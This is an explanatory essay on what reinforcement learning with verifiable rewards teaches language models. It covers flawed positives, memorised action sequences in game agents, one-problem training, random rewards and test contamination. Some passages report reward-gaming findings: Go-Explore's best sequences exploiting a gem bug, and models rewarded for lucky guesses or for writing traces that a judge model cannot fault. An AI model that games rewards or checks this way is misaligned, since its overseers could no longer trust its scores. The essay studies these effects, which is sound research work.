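A reward carries little information. Thinking Machines estimates in *LoRA Without Regret* that a policy-gradient method learns about one bit per episode, while supervised learning gets information from every token. Since an episode has thousands of tokens, reinforcement learning gets roughly 1,000 times less information per token. At one bit per episode, a run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 samples of each would provide about 320,000 bits, and the 5.3 million episodes that trained the reasoning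 model DeepSeek-R1-Zero would provide 5.3 million. Thinking Machines also found that training about 3 million added parameters on an eight-billion-parameter model worked as well as training the whole network, which fits the estimate. Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, estimates that reinforcement learning reduces the information gained per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

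A reward of 0 or 1 can carry at most one bit of information, and it reaches that maximum only when success and failure are equally likely. In the multiple-choice example, the reward carries about 0.74 bits. Only about 0.02 bits are about which method the rollout used, and nearly all the rest are about which letter is correct.

A small supply of information therefore does little to prevent memorisation, because recording the answer to a five-option question takes 2.3 bits and 32 samples could supply more than that. A small supply doesn't rule out learning a procedure either. If the model already uses a method 1 percent of the time, singling out that method takes about 6.6 bits, although building a method from nothing could take far more.

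*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that predicting text gives a model a lot of information, but most of it has little to do with succeeding at any particular task, while the single bit from a reward is entirely about success. This would explain why reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, and why it needs a capable starting model. The essay assumes, for the sake of argument, that the reward measures exactly what the developers want. That assumption is false in the guessing example, where only about a fortieth of the information in the reward is about the method.

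### The case that outcome rewards favour sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give the main argument on the other side. Let α be the chance that a trace with sound reasoning reaches the right answer, and β the chance that a trace with flawed reasoning does. They assume that α is greater than β, and call this the *Logic Prior*, since a model that has learned from a great deal of text should usually get further with good logic than with bad. If p is the share of rollouts with sound reasoning and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then in a large group the average advantages are

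- (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound reasoning,
- −p(α − β)/σ for flawed reasoning.

The first is positive and the second is negative, so Wen and colleagues conclude that p rises with each update. Substituting the values from the multiple-choice example, α = 0.95, β = 0.20 and p = 0.01, gives the same +1.83 and −0.02 as before.

The theorem gives good reason to think that rewarding lucky guesses need not teach guessing, and research on faulty verifiers supports this. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that a right answer from flawed steps is a false positive if the designer intends to reward valid reasoning. Under simple assumptions, verifier errors multiply the learning signal by one minus the sum of the two error rates. Here that is 1 − 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.75, which equals α − β. The survey finds that random errors mostly slow training down, while false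 positives that the policy can learn to trigger can make it stall or collapse. A blind guess on a new question behaves like a random error, whereas a remembered letter is a false positive that the policy can trigger whenever the question returns.

The assumption can therefore be true at the start of training and false later. On the repeated question, β starts at 0.20 and climbs towards 1 as the right letter displaces the other guesses. Once β passes 0.95, the average advantage favours guessing. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training as spurious reasoning dies out, which may happen on varied questions. They also accept that the assumption can fail when the starting model has biases that happen to lead to right answers.

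The step from the advantages to a rising p also has a gap. Suppose sound traces always succeed and have 10 percent of the probability, spread evenly over 1,000 different wordings. One stock guess has 20 percent and is also right. The other 70 percent is spread over thousands of different failures. Then α is 1 and β is about 0.22, so the Logic Prior holds by a wide margin. But if every trace has its own logit, the stock guess's logit gains 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, while each sound wording's gains only 0.00007. After the softmax, the total probability of sound reasoning falls. For the theorem's conclusion to hold here, reinforcing one sound trace would have to raise the others too. Shared parameters may well have that effect in a real network, but its size has to be measured.

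### Counting only sound successes

Wen and colleagues also define and measure *CoT-pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k traces has both a right answer and sound reasoning. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning part of a trace. They estimate CoT-pass@k with the formula for pass@k, replacing the number of traces with a right answer with the number that have both a right answer and sound reasoning.

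One of their examples is a problem from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. It concerns rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The starting model wrongly assumed that the rhombus must be a square, then placed the crossing point on the hyperbola instead of at the origin, but still got the correct answer, 480. With 1,024 attempts, even random guesses between 0 and 999 would hit the correct answer at least once about 64 percent of the time.

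They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The starting model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@k as k grew, and sometimes overtook it, as Yue and colleagues had reported. But the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-pass@k for the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because the contest took place after the starting model's training data ended.

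But the advantage was smaller on two easier test sets and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. A second comparison started with a seven-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from a stronger model's outputs. RLVR improved its single-attempt accuracy in mathematics, but at large k even CoT-pass@k showed no clear gap between the two models.

These results all depend on the judge, another language model (DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B) that checked each trace three times. Wen and colleagues reported results for three rules, which accepted a trace if at least one check, a majority, or all three approved it. Requiring all three approvals would screen out false approvals very effectively if the checks made independent mistakes, but checks by the same model probably share many mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that even nine different frontier judges are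 worth only about two independent votes.

Wen and colleagues inspected traces by hand, especially where the starting model sometimes got the answer but the judge approved none of its reasoning, and they agreed with the rejections. This is good evidence that the starting model's late successes included lucky ones, but weaker evidence about the trained model's approved traces. The judge also had instructions to count missing steps as a fault, which could favour a model that writes out more of its work. Wen and colleagues mention that the model may have learned to write reasoning in which this judge finds no error.

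In a test that didn't depend on the judge, they fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen2.5-32B on traces from different stages of an RLVR run. Copies trained on later traces were more accurate on the AIME problems, and traces from the finished model brought a copy almost to that model's own single-attempt accuracy. So the later traces contained something that helps on new problems. But the improvement also appeared when the copies learned only from traces the judge had marked as flawed. Either many of the flaws were harmless, or much of the benefit came from something other than sound logic.

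*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines the model's internal representations and concludes that RLVR changes which outputs the model produces but leaves its representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. This is compatible with higher CoT-pass@k, because a model can produce sound reasoning more often without representing errors any better.

### How often do rewarded traces contain errors?

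Several groups have measured how many rewarded traces contain flawed reasoning. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, call a trace a *flawed positive* if its answer is right but at least one step is logically invalid. They used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to look for flawed positives in the outputs of three models on mathematics problems. Between 20 and 40 percent of the traces with right answers were flawed.

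The share of correct rollouts that were flawed was highest on problems a model seldom solved and lower on those it usually solved. But when Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by RLVR, that share stayed near 30 percent even though accuracy rose steadily.

This result and the theorem can both be right. If accuracy doubles from 40 to 80 percent and the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stays at 30 percent, correct answers with sound reasoning rise from 28 to 56 percent of all rollouts, and those with flawed reasoning rise from 12 to 24 percent. Sound reasoning has become more common, as Wen and colleagues predict, but so has flawed reasoning that earns the reward.

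In Wen and colleagues' own run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the share of correct traces with sound reasoning began to rise within the first 20 training steps, but it stopped well short of 100 percent. After 400 steps, the model answered most of the fully learned training questions correctly nearly every time, yet for the median question only about 70 percent of the correct traces had sound reasoning. If 99 percent of the answers to a question are right and 70 percent of those have sound reasoning, then 29.7 percent of all traces are flawed but reach the right answer, and at most 1 percent are flawed and reach a wrong one. Flawed reasoning on that question therefore succeeds at least about 97 percent of the time. The gap between α and β has nearly closed because β rose, and, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, GRPO can't remove the remaining flaws using groups in which every answer is correct.

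Ding and colleagues also tested whether rewarding flawed positives does harm. In a trial run, they gave these traces the same negative reward as wrong answers. Scores on the 2024 AIME problems improved more slowly at first but finished well above those of ordinary RLVR. Rewarding flawed positives seems to help early, when the model has few other successes to learn from, but to hold it back later.

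The exact percentages deserve some caution. Ding and colleagues found that many models judge too harshly, objecting to trivial matters such as an unsimplified fraction. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found them too forgiving of logical gaps in solutions written by people. Human graders gave these solutions identical scores 82 percent of the time, and the models agreed with the graders much less often. Different measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), training a half-billion-parameter model on answers alone raised its CoT-pass@1 from 0.33 to 0.54, while a separate score for trace validity fell from 0.56 to 0.40.

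"Flawed" also covers several kinds of mistake. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) separates false premises and misapplied rules from arithmetic and formatting slips. A model that searches in good order, miscalculates once and corrects itself can count as flawed under Ding and colleagues' definition, even though its procedure may be usable. Conversely, a model that has memorised a valid derivation for one problem will write a trace without mistakes, and a judge who reads only that trace cannot tell that the model fails when the numbers change.

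## How did game-playing agents show that high scores can come from memorised actions?

Researchers who trained programs to play video games had to distinguish memorised actions from skill well before the question arose for language models. *The Arcade Learning Environment*, by Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, introduced the platform used in much of this work. It gives a program access to hundreds of games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The program, or agent, sees the screen, chooses a joystick action and receives points as its reward.

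### A game that always plays out the same way

The original console had no source of randomness, and the emulator starts every game in the same state. If s_t is the state of the machine at step t and a_t is the agent's action, then

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t),

and s_0 never changes. The final score therefore depends only on the list of actions. An agent can find one good list and replay it without looking at the screen, which makes its policy *open-loop*. A *closed-loop* policy chooses each action according to what is happening in the game. In a deterministic game the score can't separate the two, just as the reward on a fixed set of Countdown puzzles can't separate a stored list from a search.

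*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute, which keeps a tree of every history of actions and screens it has encountered. Because the game always responds the same way to the same actions, the Brute needs to try an action only once after a given history to determine what follows. It works backwards from the ends of the branches to estimate the value of each action, follows the best path found so far, and occasionally acts at random to look for a better one. Two histories that differ in one early move are separate branches, so nothing it learns on one helps on the other.

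After 50 million frames of play, the Brute averaged 6,909 points on Asterix, against 3,501 for DQN, a well-known neural-network agent. On Space Invaders it scored about twice as much as DQN. It did worse than DQN on the other three games in the comparison and hardly scored at all on Freeway. But in an earlier comparison, which used a different evaluation protocol, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

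### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues proposed a small change called *sticky actions*. At each frame, the emulator repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 instead of carrying out the agent's new one. If a stored list changes action 20 times, the chance that all 20 changes take effect on time is 0.75^20, or about 0.3 percent. The disturbance is mild for an agent that responds to the screen, because a new action takes effect at once 75 percent of the time and one frame late another 19 percent. The agent can also revise its choice. In Q\*bert, where one wrong hop off a pyramid loses a life, it can cancel a move before reaching the edge.

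The table gives average scores over the last 100 games of training.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost 96 percent of its score on Asterix and 90 percent on Space Invaders. DQN lost at most 11 percent on any game, and a learning method with hand-designed features lost at most 19 percent.

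The agents in these runs also trained with sticky actions, so the Brute's low scores show only that it couldn't build a good sequence under noise. An earlier experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, comes closer to showing a finished sequence breaking. An agent trained in the deterministic games performed markedly worse under several mild kinds of noise. Another version, trained with some noise, did worse in the deterministic games but held up better under noise.

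Researchers already had other ways to discourage memorisation, such as making the agent do nothing for a random number of frames at the start. A single stored action sequence then no longer works, but the game is still deterministic after the idle frames. With 0 to 30 idle frames there are only 31 possible openings, and an agent could store a sequence for each. Machado and colleagues warn that methods like the Brute still perform well with these random starts. Sticky actions add randomness throughout the game, and others soon adopted them. *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used the same 0.25 probability to stop an algorithm from memorising the correct sequence, and *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) still reported scores with and without sticky actions.

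### An agent can memorise levels and still tolerate noise

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) changed the levels instead of the controls. Their agents moved through grid mazes, collecting objects that added points and avoiding objects that subtracted them. A random seed determined each level, and the best possible score was always 2.1. The researchers trained agents with a policy-gradient method on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels, then tested them on levels from other seeds.

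On the simplest mazes, the best agents with convolutional networks scored 2.1 on their training levels in all four cases, but on new levels they averaged −0.1, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.1 respectively. Agents with the same perfect training score therefore ranged from complete failure to complete success on new mazes.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much an agent could memorise by randomly reversing the value of objects in the training levels. Each level's seed determined which objects were reversed, so an object kept its value whenever the level came back. At the highest reversal rate, each object was equally likely to be good or bad, and an agent could do well only by remembering the level. With 1,000 such levels, agents scored 2.0 in training but −0.1 on new, ordinary levels. With 10,000, the training score fell to 1.2, so the agents could no longer memorise everything.

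Agents trained on only ten ordinary levels did badly on new ones but still scored highly on the original ten when Zhang and colleagues added sticky actions, random starting positions or both, so these changes did not reveal the agents' failure to generalise. Random starts during training improved scores on new levels a little, but agents could still fit levels with random rewards almost perfectly.

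This is probably because a neural network can store which way to go from each position in each maze, instead of a list of moves. If a repeated move puts the agent a square or so off course, the network has a stored direction for that position too. The agent's policy is closed-loop, since it uses the screen to correct mistakes, but the agent has still memorised the levels.

The type of network also affected what agents learned from the same levels. With 1,000 ordinary mazes, convolutional and fully connected networks both scored 2.1 in training, but on new mazes the convolutional ones scored 2.0 and the fully connected ones 1.6. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, which suits a game where an object is worth the same wherever it appears. A larger convolutional network still did better than the fully connected one on new ordinary mazes, even though it was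 also better at memorising 10,000 randomised ones.

### How many levels did it take?

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of the number of training levels in finer steps. They built CoinRun, a game in which a character must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. A program generates each level from a seed, so the number of possible levels is practically unlimited. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, however many levels it had. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by a three-layer convolutional network and by a deeper one.

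| Training levels | Three-layer, training | Three-layer, new | Deeper, training | Deeper, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 CoinRun levels, both networks solved almost every training level but only two thirds of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, the gap between the two scores shrank from about 33 percentage points to less than 2 for the three-layer network, and almost disappeared for the deeper one. The three-layer network's training score also fell as levels were added, which suggests that it had relied on memorisation to score almost perfectly on 100 levels. The agents trained on 100 levels had still learned something that worked on new levels, though CoinRun levels vary widely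 in difficulty and some of the new ones would have been easy.

The number of training levels needed to close the gap between performance on training levels and new ones depends on the task. In a maze game by Cobbe and colleagues, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99 percent of those and 87 percent of new ones, and the gap closed only with about 128,000 training mazes. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins, the gap closed by 25,600 levels, where agents scored an average of 12.2, but agents trained on unlimited levels reached about 16. Agents can therefore perform as well on new levels as on their training levels and still may not perform well on either.

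In the harder game, the score on the training levels fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. Cobbe and colleagues think the wider range of difficulty acted as a curriculum, making agents more likely to learn skills that also helped on other training levels. If so, variety can make learning a reusable skill the easier way to earn reward.

They also found that, with 500 CoinRun levels, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training improved results on new levels more than standard remedies for overfitting such as dropout. Zhang and colleagues had found little benefit from sticky actions in their mazes, so the effect of noise seems to depend on the game and the kind of noise. Noise is also not a good test of generalisation, because an agent can tolerate it on levels it has memorised.

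CoinRun's test levels all come from the same generator as its training levels. Cobbe and colleagues cite work by Justesen and colleagues in which agents' success on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generator made the training levels.

### Turning a stored sequence into a skill

A memorised sequence can still help an agent learn. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, a player must make hundreds of precise moves between rewards, so an agent that explores at random almost never sees a reward to learn from. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) splits the problem into finding a solution and making it reliable.

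The search runs in the deterministic game. The algorithm keeps an archive of the different situations it has reached and the actions that led to each. It picks a situation, restores the emulator to that point, acts at random for a while, and adds any new situations to the archive. This phase uses no neural network. Like the Brute, it produces action sequences that work only if nothing in the game changes.

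A neural network then trains with both sticky actions and random idle frames. It starts near the end of a stored sequence and practises by reinforcement learning until it scores at least as well from there as the sequence did. The starting point then moves back a little and the network practises again, and this repeats until it can play from the beginning. The network is rewarded for the game's score rather than for copying the stored actions, so it may find a better route.

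Of 100 searches run without game-specific information, 57 completed the first level. In 51 of those, the highest-scoring sequence of actions exploited a bug that keeps the player in a treasure room where gems continue to appear. Ecoffet and colleagues filtered out such sequences before training because they ranked as the best solutions by score.

Training from a single sequence succeeded in 40 percent of attempts. Training from ten sequences at once succeeded in all five attempts, and the resulting policies completed the first level in 99.8 percent of noisy test games. Having several sequences helps, but this doesn't prove that they helped one another. An attempt counted as successful if the network matched any one of the ten, and ten independent tries at 40 percent each would produce at least one success 99.4 percent of the time.

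Some of the trained networks went beyond their examples. In a version where the search also tracked the player's position, room, level and keys, the stored sequences ended at level 3, but the networks completed an average of 49.7 levels. Later levels are nearly identical to the third apart from the displayed score and the timing of hazards, so the networks generalised only to small changes. In another game, Pitfall, the networks averaged 59,494 points, although the best example had scored 45,643. However, training worked only with shortened sequences and failed with full-length ones, possibly because some situations look alike but require different actions.

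Some stored solutions can't be made reliable. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine an agent that must cross a busy highway. If the traffic is the same every time, the search can find a gap that lets the agent run straight across, which is quicker than using a bridge. Once the traffic varies, no policy can run across safely. If every stored solution runs across the highway, training has no reliable solution to start from, so they suggest also keeping slower solutions such as the bridge. Their later paper, *First return, then explore* (2020), again evaluated every Go-Explore score with both sticky actions and idle frames.

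### What carries over to language models

Two tests from this work apply to language models. A tester can disturb execution, for example by altering a step halfway through a trace and letting the model continue, or change the problem instance, as an out-of-distribution test does. The Brute fails when its execution is disturbed, whereas Zhang and colleagues' overfitted agents can handle disturbances but fail on new mazes. Disturbing execution therefore mainly shows whether a model depends on one exact path, and can't replace a test on changed instances.

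The Brute could ignore the screen because every game began in the same way, but a language model with a stored list of Countdown equations would have to use the prompt to identify the problem and retrieve the right equation, much as the maze agents recognised their levels. Language models also don't normally face anything like sticky actions, since each token they sample is added to the text unchanged.

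The other large difference is prior knowledge. The game agents began with untrained networks and had to learn even what an obstacle was from their training levels. A language model has already been trained on a lot of arithmetic and many descriptions of search, so we can't use the CoinRun figures to estimate how many training problems it needs. It may also solve some changed instances before any reinforcement learning, so we have to test the starting model on them too.

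## What is learned when training uses one problem or random rewards?

Because language models start with so much knowledge, they can improve under training that would be useless for a game-playing agent. Some researchers have trained a model on a single problem, and others have given rewards at random. In some of these experiments, test scores rose by 20 points or more. A model can learn little from a single problem beyond its answer, and random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so much of the improvement must come from what the model could already do.

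### One problem about wind on a sail

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, with GRPO on a single problem. Each batch contained 128 copies of the problem, with eight rollouts per copy, so the model attempted it 1,024 times per step. Training on one geometry problem raised accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, from 36.0 to 73.6 percent, and average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6 to 35.7 percent. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave almost the same results, 73.6 and 35.9 percent.

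Wang and colleagues found the geometry problem by training on all 1,209 problems and ranking them by how much the model's accuracy on each varied during that training. The ranking mattered little, since two problems near the bottom raised MATH-500 accuracy to 71.4 and 72.2 percent. A problem with a wrong label and one too hard for the model gave the weakest results, 54.0 and 45.0 percent.

Another successful problem asks for the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. The solution is the cube root of 2048, about 12.70, but the dataset lists 12.8. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 58 percent of samples and 12.8 in only 6 percent. Training accuracy approached 100 percent within 100 steps, so the model apparently learned to give the less accurate answer to this prompt. Its average test score still rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With the geometry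 problem, the average rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000, also long after training accuracy had levelled off.

Overfitting became visible in the traces after about 1,400 steps (1.4 million attempts) on the sail problem and about 1,800 steps on the geometry problem. By step 1,860, the model's traces for the sail problem mixed correct working with unrelated words in several languages. Its answers to test problems were still readable, and it solved 74 percent of MATH-500.

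These results show that training on very few examples can produce more than memorisation. On the sail problem, the model learned first an inexact answer and later a bizarre way of writing, but neither spread to the test problems. Updates from the same rollouts also improved its behaviour on other prompts.

### Did the single problem teach a procedure?

The evidence that the model learned a new procedure is weak. Before training, it could usually carry out every step of the sail problem except the final cube root. On one test problem, the untrained model repeated the word "Highlight" and never gave an answer. Learning to avoid such loops and to put the answer where the grader checks for it would raise scores on every topic. This fits the findings that training on one geometry problem also improved scores in algebra and number theory, and that scores on the training problem's own topic did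 not consistently improve more than others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better formatting may explain most of the gain from some single problems and a similarly large part of the gain from the full set, but they report that the sail problem gave a clear improvement beyond formatting.

They also varied the training objective and the label for the sail problem. By default, the objective included an *entropy bonus*, a term that encourages more varied outputs whether or not they are correct. The table shows the best MATH-500 score in each run.

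| Training on the sail problem | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 36.0 |
| Every term in the objective switched off | 39.8 |
| Entropy bonus only, no reward | 63.4 |
| Reward only, label 12.8 | 71.8 |
| Full objective, label 12.8 | 74.8 |
| Full objective, label 12.7 | 73.4 |
| Full objective, label 4 | 57.0 |
| Full objective, a label the model never guesses | 64.4 |

The run with every term switched off had nothing to learn from, so its 3.8-point gain probably reflects evaluation noise and the choice of the best score. The entropy bonus alone, with no reward, added 27 points, perhaps because more randomness helps the model escape loops. The bonus also seems to explain much of the late improvement. The reward has no effect once all eight rollouts in a group are correct, and test scores barely improved after step 150 without the bonus.

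The reward still accounted for a difference of about 11 points between the full objective and the entropy bonus alone. Training with the label 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes guesses, also brought training accuracy to its ceiling, but the test score was lower than with a label the model never produced. So the content of the rewarded traces matters, and reinforcing a wrong answer can hurt performance on other problems.

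Changing the prompt can produce much of the same improvement without training. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, made the same model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python." Its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 36.2 to 60.4 percent, although it could not run the code it wrote.

The effect is also much smaller in some other models. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model from Meta, on the sail problem alone, and its six-benchmark average rose from 17.5 to 19.0 percent. Training on the full set of a thousand problems raised it only to 19.8 percent, so the two results were close because neither kind of training helped much. Shao and colleagues repeated one-problem training on ten models and found that it worked on the Qwen models but often failed on the others.

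Later work keeps the idea but chooses the problem based on the model. According to *ReSI-Math* (2026), the most informative problem may change as the policy does. It also describes a related result for on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model guides a weaker one on the weaker model's own outputs. Training on a single prompt recovered a large part of the gain from the full dataset. *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a few training problems can be enough for non-trivial performance gains. Such gains need not mean that the model has learned a new method.

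### Rewards that ignore the answer

Shao and colleagues removed the connection between reward and correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model from the same family, for 300 steps on a set of mathematics problems, changing only the reward rule between runs. Before training, the model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
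| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Any response, with probability 0.5 | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The incorrect reward may work partly because many of the wrong labels are close to the right ones, so mostly sound reasoning still earns a reward. It may also help by requiring the model to produce an answer the program can read. Neither explanation applies to the random reward.

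Shao and colleagues looked for a habit that the random reward could have amplified. Before training, 65 percent of the model's MATH-500 responses contained Python code, and the model wrote both the program and its supposed output. These responses were right 61 percent of the time, compared with about 28 percent for responses without code. Under random rewards, the share of responses containing code eventually rose to 95.6 percent. Averaged over the rewards, 58 percent of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from ordinary language to code. Telling the original model to use Python raised its score by 15 points, which supports the idea that using code helped cause the improvement.

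But code is only part of the explanation. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only responses without Python, the format reward stopped helping but the incorrect reward worked as well as before on MATH-500. Correct rewards also had a different long-term effect, with the share of responses using code rising at first but later falling as the model became more accurate in ordinary language. Random rewards do not push the model towards whichever method works better.

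The gains rarely extended to models outside the Qwen family. Llama and OLMo 2, whose training data is public, improved little or got worse under random rewards. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* therefore recommends testing new training methods on several model families and including random or other uninformative rewards as controls.

Some of the reported gains may also come from scoring the starting model too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers, including the one-problem and random-reward papers, with official results and standardised evaluations. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the starting model did when tested properly. They concede that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because some of the official scores used worked examples in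 the prompt. But such examples don't change the model's parameters, so they can only bring out what it can already do.

### Why random rewards can still move a policy

With random rewards, every class of trace has the same expected reward, so r_i equals J in the average update, π_i (r_i − J), and the expected change is zero. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used this to test training algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, which follow the true policy gradient closely. It changed considerably with GRPO and its predecessor PPO, and with GRPO it rose under one random seed and fell under another. They concluded that the changes in accuracy come from shortcuts in GRPO and PPO, not from the reward.

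In another experiment, GRPO was given two actions that were equally good on average, and it drifted towards the one that started out more probable. Plain policy gradient showed no such bias.

The main suspected cause is *clipping*, which limits how far one batch of rollouts can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20 percent, a positive advantage stops raising the probability once it is more than 20 percent above its old value, but a negative advantage can still lower it. The opposite holds when the probability is more than 20 percent below its old value. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, so the net effect of clipping is to pull it back when it has moved past the limit.

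This pull is lopsided for tokens that are already likely. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token with probability 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the token can only be pulled up, when its probability falls below 0.68. A token with probability 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and can be pulled in either direction. On average, clipping therefore favours what the model was already likely to write.

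Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, and none of the runs reproduced the improvement within 650 steps. Performance in unclipped runs sometimes rose and sometimes fell, depending on the random seed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that clipping is the cause. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, it argues that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a signal. It instead attributes the improvement to stronger models writing fewer wrong answers for the random reward to reinforce by accident.

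### Test questions the model already knew

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5 had seen the test questions and their solutions before reinforcement learning began. They gave models only the first part of each question and checked whether the continuation matched the missing text exactly. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model completed word for word.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, first 40% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, first 60% shown | Llama3.1-8B, first 40% shown | Llama3.1-8B, first 60% shown |
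|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 39.2 | 54.6 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 36.1 | 42.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 41.2 percent of MATH-500 questions when it was shown only the first 40 percent of each question. The missing text usually contains information needed to solve the problem, so this is strong evidence of memorisation. On LiveMathBench, which was newer than the model, it answered only 2 percent correctly even when shown 60 percent of each question.

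Memorisation could explain why random rewards seem to work on MATH-500. A memorised solution is already likely, and clipping makes likely text more likely. The gains from uninformative rewards were much smaller on newer questions. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised scores by 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME problems, but on the 2025 problems all the alternatives to correct rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The AIME has 30 questions, so 4.5 points is little more than one question.

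But if the model already knew the answers, its starting score should have been higher, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) notes. Formatting is probably part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues found that wrapping questions in Qwen's official chat template greatly lowered the starting model's score, and that the apparent gain from reinforcement learning was mostly a return to the score without the template. They interpret this as recall, but a model that could solve the problems by reasoning would show the same recovery.

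Some evidence also suggests that recall is not the complete explanation. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in benchmark questions, which it could not have done by repeating stored answers. Training on a few problems also helped on test sets that the model could not recite. For example, Wang and colleagues raised its Minerva score from 11.0 to 35.3 percent by training it on 16 problems. That gain could come from better formatting, but it probably doesn't come from memory of the questions.

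### What happens on clean problems?

Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations so that the model could not answer from memory. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on 300 others. Because exact answers often had many decimal places, the correct reward was a score that rose as the model's answer got closer to the true value, rather than a simple 0 or 1.

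With this reward, performance improved steadily and eventually exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most small gains on five-step calculations, which mostly disappeared on ten-step ones. Rewarding inaccuracy made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination caused the earlier gains. But their clean problems are also of a different kind from those in MATH-500. They involve long decimal arithmetic, where a model has less room to improve by changing its formatting or method.

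Later experiments with synthetic word problems complicate that conclusion. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points before its release. One version, from early in the final phase of its original training, started at 13.5 percent and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards. Four of its eight runs ended between 59.0 and 77.5 percent on newly generated problems. Across twelve versions from that phase, however, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three.

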